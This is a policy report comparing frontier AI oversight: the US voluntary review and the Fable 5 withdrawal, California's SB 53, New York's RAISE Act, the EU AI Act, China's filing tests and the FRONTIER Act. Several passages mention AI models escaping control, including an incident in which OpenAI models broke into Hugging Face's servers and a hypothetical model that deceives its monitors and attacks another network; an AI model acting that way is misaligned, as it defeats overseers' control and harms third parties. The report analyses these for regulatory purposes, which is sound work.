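The White House would reject the first premise, citing the order's disclaimer against mandatory licensing. If a licence means a permission that the law requires, the White House is right about the framework, because no rule requires developers to wait for approval. But the disclaimer governs only how officials may read one section of the order, while Conner's argument concerns how companies behave.

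"Impossible" is still too strong, because Anthropic released Fable 5 without anyone's permission and the public used it for three days. The government then withdrew it, which is closer to a product recall. A product that needs a licence stays off the market until officials approve it, whereas one subject only to recall can stay on sale unless they intervene.

The difference between a voluntary review and a licence shrinks when a developer expects a recall. Suppose a new model earns $10 million a day. Waiting 13 days for officials, as OpenAI did, would cost $130 million. Releasing at once and then losing the model for 18 days would cost $500 million: $180 million in sales and perhaps another $320 million from customers who leave. If waiting removes the risk, the developer is better off waiting when it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 26%. At 5%, it would release at once. A power to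 withdraw models can therefore work like a licence, but only if companies think officials are fairly likely to use it.

The second premise has the best evidence, because the government did stop Fable 5. It used export law rather than the June order, but Kessler, the head of the export-control agency (BIS), presented the agency's powers as the consequence of staying out of the order's voluntary scheme. When Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. His testimony undermines any defence of the framework that treats the order and the export powers as unrelated.

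The separate legal basis does limit the power in other ways. The June letter restricted access only for foreign nationals, so a developer that could verify its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. A court might also reject the theory that access is an export. Neither would have helped Anthropic, because it had only 90 minutes to comply on a Friday evening.

The government's demonstrated power also does not extend to every model. The framework, as sources describe it, leaves out open-weight models, and the export regulations exempt software that its developer has already published widely. A company that planned to post its weights online could therefore expect much less interference. The conclusion that the review amounts to a licence still stands, but only for closed models near the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI could not easily avoid review by publishing their weights,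 because their income depends on keeping them private.

The third premise is the most doubtful. No published rule penalises a developer for declining a review, and a company may have its own reasons to cooperate. OpenAI had begun working with the administration before the directive against Anthropic, and officials can offer expertise and classified knowledge that help a company find flaws. Conner argues that OpenAI must also have noticed what happened to its rival. This is very likely, since the White House request came less than two weeks after the directive. It explains why a company might feel pressure, but doesn't establish how much the pressure mattered.

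Anthropic's case would be stronger evidence if the order of events were clearer. According to Transformer, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release of its latest models. If officials asked before 9 June, Anthropic refused a voluntary request and lost its models within days, which would come close to a penalty for refusing. If the official meant the later request that Sacks described, the directive followed a dispute about a specific flaw in a model already on sale.

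Both episodes also happened within one month, before the framework existed, and involved only two companies. Rozenshtein noted at the time that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models of comparable ability. The two episodes are therefore weak evidence of a permanent system, although the withheld emails clearing trusted partners show that officials were still approving early users in mid-September. The argument fits the summer of 2026 well, but whether it describes American practice in general depends on what has happened to models released since then.

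### Releases since August

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, also came out late. On 7 August the company said it was slowing the release because of the model's cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Officials had briefed companies on the framework that week, but companies still did not know how to approach the government or how long a review would take.

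OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, which Sol had not reached. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's own safety framework required stronger safeguards before the company could release such a model. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the US government was among the small group of testers with full access to Astra's cyber capabilities.

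Two days later OpenAI launched the model for a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, describes the company's own safeguards and tests, and outside attempts to break them. It does not mention a government request, review or approval.

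The contrast with GPT-5.6 has several possible explanations. The government may have made no request because OpenAI had already slowed down and restricted the most dangerous abilities on its own. The review may have gone more smoothly, as Altman had predicted in July for the next model. Or OpenAI may have agreed to similar conditions and chosen not to publicise them. On the public record, OpenAI was waiting mainly for its own safeguards with Astra, so the case gives Conner's third premise little direct support.

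The September releases that the White House wanted kept from British testers are better evidence that a voluntary review amounts to a licence, because a senior official said the policy had been for American authorities to test every new frontier model first. If so, American testing before release had become routine by the autumn. The remark does not show whether either company would have held back its launch if the tests had gone badly.

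It is not clear whether officials reviewed two later releases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, or asked for changes to either. Under its June promise, Anthropic had to offer officials early access to Fable 5.2 if it judged that the model advanced the frontier enough. The licensing argument would be weaker if a developer had released a covered model over officials' objections and faced no consequences, but no such case appears to be public.

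### Who wants such a power, and on what terms

Few of the people who object to the current arrangement want the government to have no role. The R Street Institute comes closest. It argues that every AI model, like all software, will have flaws that need patching, and it objects to a government "kill-switch" that officials could use whenever somebody reports a flaw. This is a good objection to shutting down a whole product over a minor bypass, but it is less convincing for a flaw that would give the public the full abilities of Mythos 5, because an attacker could do serious harm before the developer finished a patch.

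Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Days before the directive, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power to stop models that present unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against political favouritism. After the directive, the company asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Axios reported in late June that Anthropic and OpenAI had both pressed the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a fixed procedure. Such a procedure would suit companies that can afford compliance staff, but it would make it harder for officials to treat similar models differently.

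Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to leaving the power with a president alone, and he distrusts this president because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk". He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Rozenshtein is more willing to find a legal basis for the directive, but he also wants Congress to write standards and a process. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which led the September campaign to publish the framework, favours enforceable federal rules, so it seems to object to review being secret and optional, not to review itself.

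The White House's position has practical advantages, since a voluntary arrangement can change as quickly as the models do and spares developers from waiting for approval required by law. But CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, says voluntary frameworks may need to be backed by tools that can force compliance. It also says the government "reviewed and cleared" Fable 5 before launch. There is good evidence that the government reviewed the model, but it is doubtful that it cleared it, because the White House says it does not grant clearance and one official said the administration had wanted a pause.

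A public standard for judging jailbreaks might have shortened the June dispute. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same work, but it might still score high on ease of use. Developers have an interest in how the scale turns out, so officials would need to test its scores independently before relying on them.

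Conner's safeguards would have changed the June case more directly. Compulsory disclosure could have forced the department to state its evidence, which the letter did not contain. Access to the courts would have let Anthropic or Legion challenge that evidence, but only if a judge could act quickly. The controls lasted 18 days, so a hearing in the third week would not have restored the models any sooner.

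## Duties fixed by law in California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union have set out frontier developers' duties, and the penalties for breaching them, in published law, whereas few people have seen the federal framework. The three laws mainly require a developer to write down how it handles severe risks, show some of its documents to the public and others to officials, and then do what it wrote. None of them requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model.

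### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts. SB 53 follows the report they published in June 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

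The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits this to incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

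A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous model, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights. The law sets neither the thresholds nor a minimum standard for the safeguards, but the company must "implement" and "comply with" whatever it publishes.

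The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can publish this information in a system card, the technical description that leading developers already release with a new model. Because the company may publish the report at launch, it does not have to give outsiders a chance to object beforehand.

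Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. The requirement partly covers models that never leave the company, which the June order's release window does not cover.

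Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The term covers only theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if somebody is hurt; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

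The reporting requirement might not have covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers. Without an injury or a billion dollars in damage, only the part about deception could apply. OpenAI would have had to file a report only if the models had deceived the company to escape, outside a test of that behaviour, and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An escape that exploited an ordinary software flaw might not qualify.

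Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, does not report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The penalty clause names only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents. No California official can use the law to stop a release. The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger or a violation.

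### New York's RAISE Act

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They replaced the operative part of the act and removed the ban on unsafe deployment. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

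The amended act closely follows SB 53. It uses the same thresholds for compute and revenue, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require as identical. The wording differs slightly, in that New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. A court might expect more from a New York document, but a developer can write one document that meets the stricter wording and post it for both states.

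The most practical difference between New York's rules and California's is how quickly developers must report incidents. Under the New York State Senate's text, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore cannot gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished. Both states define an incident the same way, so New York would receive reports of the same small set of events sooner.

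New York also requires large developers to register. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners, which in a privately held company include anyone with a stake of 5% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners.

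This report classes the duty to file as a notification, though it somewhat resembles a licence because a company that has not filed may not operate. The statement describes the company rather than the safety of its model, and the act lists no safety grounds on which officials could reject it. A developer also does not have to file a new statement for each model. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company in this class.

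The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the state's bank and insurance regulator, the Department of Financial Services, will oversee New York's RAISE Act. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on 21 September that DIGIT had hired Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced that she was hiring for a unit to enforce this and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). James can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

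DIGIT can write rules to implement the act, and may consider requiring more reports or publications. New York could therefore require developers to send their safety frameworks directly to DIGIT, for example, or to share more information after an incident, without another vote in the legislature. The rulemaking clause covers implementing existing duties and gathering information, so it would be a weak basis for requiring developers to wait for approval. California's emergency office has no comparable general power under SB 53.

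Illinois may soon have a similar law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists an Illinois statute, SB 315, that takes effect in 2027.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union regulates general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55 of its AI Act. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, which it does through its AI Office. A developer that put a model on the European market before August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

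Article 51 defines models with systemic risk, mainly through the compute threshold described earlier. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice may be due before training starts. The developer can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

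Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The developer must draw up technical documentation that the AI Office can request, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, in writing, before putting the model on the market. The representative keeps the documents available to officials and answers their questions.

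The EU AI Act's safety duties are in Article 55 and apply only to models with systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines that hold it. The EU requires testing directly, whereas California and New York require a company to describe its approach to testing and follow that description. Article 55 does not specify a test or a pass mark.

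The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. The code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the act, and others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety and security chapter concerns four main risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory first has to complete a safety framework, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before releasing it. For each risk, it then defines tiers, tests which tier the model has reached, and decides whether the remaining danger is acceptable with a margin for error. Signatories have promised to reduce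 any unacceptable danger before going ahead.

The company puts the results in a Safety and Security Model Report and sends it to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The report describes the model, its behavior, its safeguards and how the company tested it. The company must also explain why it decided to proceed and what could later make that reasoning wrong. For example, it might write that the model is safe to release because it cannot complete an attack on a defended network alone, and that this reasoning would no longer hold if a new tool let it do so. Officials can then watch for such a tool. A California transparency report need not explain the decision to proceed or what could undermine it.

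Signatories also agree to let independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version explaining why it is proceeding. Officials normally receive the unredacted report. Signatories publish a summary only if doing so would help to assess or reduce the risks.

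The code's deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property. If an AI model broke into another company's systems, the incident would fit the five-day category much better than any of California's definitions.

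Developers do not need the AI Office's approval before launching a model, but the office can request documents, test the model itself and ask the developer to fix a problem. If necessary, the Commission can restrict the model's availability in the EU or require the developer to withdraw it. This power is much stronger than either state's, though officials will normally have the evidence to use it only after the model is on the market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

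By early December 2026, four months after gaining these powers, the Commission had apparently not announced a fine or restriction against any general-purpose model. This is weak evidence of leniency, because a first case would probably begin with requests for documents, which officials need not make public, and could easily take longer than four months.

### The duties side by side

The table covers a company that counts as a large frontier developer in both states and whose model has systemic risk under EU law. It lists the Code of Practice's deadlines where they are more exact than the EU AI Act's.

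| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Early notice to officials | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold |
| Needed by release | Published safety framework and transparency report | The same, plus a current disclosure statement | Evaluation, risk mitigation, technical documents, published summary of training data; under the code, a model report |
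| Main readers | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal risks and incidents | The public; DIGIT for registration, internal risks and incidents | The AI Office; businesses that build on the model |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Power to stop a release | None | None on safety grounds | No approval step, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
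| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but does not require them to get approval first.

### One closed model in all three places

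Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $20 billion plans to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above every threshold. It has signed the European code and already sells older frontier models in all three places. It decides the size of the training run on 1 September 2026, and plans to release the model to a few partners on 1 February 2027 and to the public on 1 April.

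The company must first notify the European Commission. It knows on 1 September that the model will pass the EU threshold, so the notice is due by 15 September, four and a half months before anyone outside the company can use the model. California and New York require no notice of a planned training run.

Next, the company must have a disclosure statement on file with DIGIT in New York by 1 January 2027, because it already operates frontier models there. The statement does not have to mention the new model's abilities. The company also checks that the safety framework on its website meets California's and New York's requirements, and gives the AI Office a complete copy of the version it uses for the European code.

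The partners who receive the model on 1 February include a Californian power company, a New York bank and a German bank. All three will use it in their own business, which counts as deployment under the state laws, so the developer must publish its transparency report by that day. One report can serve both states. Supplying the German bank probably places the model on the EU market, so the model report, technical documents, public summary of the training data and European representative must also be in place by then. If the developer waited until April to supply the German bank, it could deliver most of its European documents two months later.

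If the company also volunteers for the federal review, the government could have access to the model from 2 January. Neither state's law depends on that review, and a good result does not excuse the company from any of its filings.

The public launch on 1 April requires no further transparency report unless the company has substantially changed the model since February. The AI Office might read the model report and ask questions, but the company can launch before hearing from it or either of the other two authorities.

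Suppose the company discovers at 9 am on Monday 3 May that the model has deceived its monitors and attacked another firm's network. The incident endangers nobody's life but meets the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. The company must tell DIGIT by 9 am on Thursday 6 May, the AI Office by 8 May if the attack is a serious cybersecurity breach, and California by 18 May. It would probably write one report for the Thursday deadline and send it to all three.

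### The federal attempt to override state laws

The Trump administration wants to replace state rules such as these with a single national policy. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which called for a "minimally burdensome" national approach. Spangler reports that the order announced an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with that policy. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and tied some federal broadband money to the states' conduct.

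An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges to block it. A court can do so if federal law overrides, or preempts, the statute, either because Congress has said so or because the two conflict. It can also strike down a statute that violates the Constitution, for example by placing too heavy a burden on trade between states. Congress could override state laws directly, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Congress has not since passed a law that displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

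Both states have kept regulating AI since Trump's order. Hochul signed the final RAISE Act three months after the order and opened registration in November 2026, and California passed two more AI laws in September. California State Senator Josh Becker sees an opportunity for the state to set standards that others could follow, according to his office's *Becker helps lead the way for AI controls*. There appears to be no public court ruling against either state's frontier law, so a developer should treat both as binding.

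The White House objects mainly to the cost of differing state laws. An official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine innovation, and that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. So far, California's and New York's laws conflict little. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour limit also meets California's 15-day limit, and it can use the same safety framework and transparency report in both states. The objection would be much stronger if each state required its own tests or auditors, because a company might then have to repeat expensive work or satisfy two incompatible standards.

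SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California's emergency office may also accept a federal "law, regulation, or guidance document" on incident reporting in place of the state's requirements if it is at least roughly as strict. New York has a similar provision but still requires a copy of each report. The federal framework is unlikely to qualify while it is unpublished, because a state official would have to compare its reporting requirements with the state's.

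Another clause in SB 53 could matter more for companies that work with federal testers. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer. A developer could rely on this clause if its contract forbade it to disclose a test result that SB 53 would otherwise require it to summarise. It is less clear that the clause would cover a testing agreement that is not legally binding, such as CAISI's 2024 memoranda. The developer could also redact details to protect national security, but it would have to explain the redaction as far as security allowed.

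### Whether documents change anything

The main objection to the state laws is that companies write the documents, choose the thresholds and judge their own results. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the California expert report that inspired SB 53: "Transparency alone is insufficient". The experts cited tobacco companies, which misled the public about smoking despite the available evidence, and concluded that someone independent has to check what an industry tells the public.

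Supporters can reply that a published promise is more than publicity once the state can enforce it. For example, OpenAI has promised to strengthen its safeguards before releasing a model with Critical cyber abilities, such as GPT-6 Astra. Before SB 53, OpenAI could have ignored that promise and faced only some bad press. Now, if it released such a model without the safeguards, the attorney general could sue it for failing to comply with its safety framework. Employees who knew of the breach could report it with legal protection, and a misleading statement about the safeguards would be a further violation.

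This is a good reply when the promise is specific. If a company promises to test before release whether each model can help with biological weapons, skipping a test clearly breaks the promise, but a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards can defend almost any decision. The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to make safety frameworks vaguer, although New York limits this by requiring detail.

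SB 53 also allows a large developer to change its safety framework, with 30 days to publish the modified framework and its reasons if the change is material. On its face, the text would allow a company to weaken a safeguard on 1 October, release a model on 2 October and publish the change on 31 October. The transparency report due on 2 October would have to summarise the steps taken under the framework, so a reader might notice the difference, but nobody could require the company to restore the old safeguard.

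The penalties are small for a large company. For the developer in the example, which earns $20 billion a year, California's maximum of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of revenue, New York's $3 million about 79 minutes, and the largest European fine, 3% of turnover ($600 million), about eleven days. Several violations could each bring a penalty, and a lawsuit could also hurt the company by exposing its internal records and alarming its customers. But a developer that expected to earn tens of millions of dollars a day from a new model would not delay it for fear of the state fines alone.

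The European law addresses more of the objection, because officials receive the company's reasoning, can run their own tests and can restrict a model. It is not yet known whether they will use these powers firmly. The state laws address the objection only partly. They make it riskier to lie or to break a clear promise, which should improve the behaviour of a company that already has a serious safety framework, but they do much less about a company whose promises are weak from the start.

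### California's move towards outside checks

California has begun to act on the part of the expert report that SB 53 left out. State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 changed considerably before it passed. *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from McNerney's office, describes an amended version in which a state commission of industry experts, academics and officials would have written voluntary AI safety standards. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, minimum standards would have covered compliance with California law, and advanced standards would have recognised systems that went substantially further.

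Becker's declaration in the records suit probably concerns SB 813. Protect Democracy filed the declaration on 1 September. The Assembly had passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 two days earlier, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

Newsom signed SB 813 and its companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September. The final version of SB 813 seems narrower than the one with a standards commission. It is titled "Independent verification organizations" and sets criteria for designating such organisations, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out audits covered by the law, which examine the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

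Neither law appears to require a frontier developer to pass an audit before releasing a model. Both regulate the auditors, which will matter if a later law makes audits compulsory. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on what models can do.

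On 18 September Newsom went further and ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later the state published recommendations that would change SB 53's basic approach. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state itself would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also let officials cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. In an emergency, officials could order an immediate shutdown.

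The recommendations largely reflect the critics' case against relying on company documents. They would also intensify the dispute with Washington, because state-set tests and the power to switch off a model would burden a national business much more than a reporting requirement. Developers have no duty to follow the recommendations yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor and the legislature will have to decide whether to turn them into law.

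## Government approval before release, in force in China and proposed in the US Congress

China's rules require a company to pass a government review before it offers a chatbot to the general public in mainland China, which the laws of California, New York and the European Union do not. One recent bill in the US Congress would set a requirement at least as strict as China's. Several others would let the government stop a dangerous model without requiring routine approval.

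### China's review of public AI services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this condition to include almost any public chatbot.

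The filing works as an approval process. The company sends its documents and its own test results to the CAC's provincial office. That office checks them, tries out the model and passes the case to the national office, which makes the final decision. The company can open the service to the public once officials accept the filing. Baidu's Ernie Bot, one of the first to pass, opened to the public on 31 August 2023, five and a half months after Baidu presented it.

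The measures set no time limit for the decision, and companies have typically waited several months. An employee of a company in Hangzhou, quoted in the Financial Times in July 2024, said its model failed at first and the company had to guess why. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. A business that builds its product on somebody else's accepted model can usually register with the provincial office instead, which is a shorter process.

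### What the Chinese tests measure

The tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to judge filings. It largely keeps the tests in a technical document of February 2024, which lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The first group includes calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the country's image, terrorism and pornography.

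The company writes its own banks of questions and draws samples from them:

| Bank of questions | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

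The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss politics, history or religion. Company staff grade a sample of the answers, and software checks more samples. The company must also check its training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.

China has published the kinds of question, the sample size and the pass mark for its test, details that the US government keeps secret under the June order. A company can run the whole test before it applies, but it still can't be sure of the result because officials also put their own questions to the model.

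These tests reveal very little about the dangers that led to the June order. They measure what a model will write, whereas the NSA's benchmark measures what a model can do to a computer network. A 90% pass mark also makes sense only for ordinary content, because it allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, and even one working design for a biological weapon would be too many. A Chinese government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of human control, but it is guidance and adds no test to the filing.

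The measures regulate public services, so they do not require approval for publishing a model's weights. DeepSeek, for example, can post a new model for download without a filing, but a company that offers the same model as a public chatbot in China must file. The measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover unreleased models.

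### The FRONTIER Act

The bills in Congress define danger differently from the Chinese standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the American bills it compared define catastrophic risk by thresholds of harm, generally more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The main bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page text that also covers the workforce, cybersecurity and research. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Trahan's office, says the draft would have given CAISI the statutory basis it lacks. The draft already used the idea of independent verification organisations. It was meant to gather comments and had not been introduced as a bill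 when LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote about it.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill on frontier models alone, with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the 10^26 threshold and sorts developers by size:

| Developer | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI development spending over the same period | Main added duty |
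|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

Counting spending as well as revenue helps the law cover well-funded start-ups with few sales, because $50 million in three years is a low threshold. But the Commerce Department could only raise the thresholds, so it could not extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computation.

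An under secretary of commerce would license private organisations as verifiers after checking their methods and their independence from the industry, and could revoke a licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be unsafe. A verifier would have to report at least every six months, and within seven days of finding that an earlier favourable judgement no longer holds. It would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is harder than judging whether a company kept its promises, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

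Nobody would have to approve a model before release. A very large developer could train and release one between two of its verifier's reports, unless the verifier stepped in early or the under secretary ordered an extra assessment. For security reasons, a developer could delay publishing its report on a confidential preview if it sent the report to the government. This exception would suit a release to trusted partners.

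The Secretary of Commerce could, however, stop a model at any stage, including before release, by finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that reaches the same conclusion would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could initially act on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem, but could skip that step if the danger was too urgent.

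If a developer receives such a provisional order on 1 March, it must obey at once. It has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and if it asks that day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. At the hearing, the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order ends by 15 April unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding.

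The developer could challenge only the final order in court, apart from claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington would overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, a standard that favours the government. A mistaken order that lasted 18 days, as the controls on Anthropic's models did, could therefore end before a judge looked at the evidence.

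Anthropic would still have been better off in June under the bill. The Secretary would have had to describe the danger in writing, say what would end the order and notify Congress within three days. A bypass that exposed minor, already known software flaws would have been unlikely to meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which uses the same thresholds of harm as California's SB 53.

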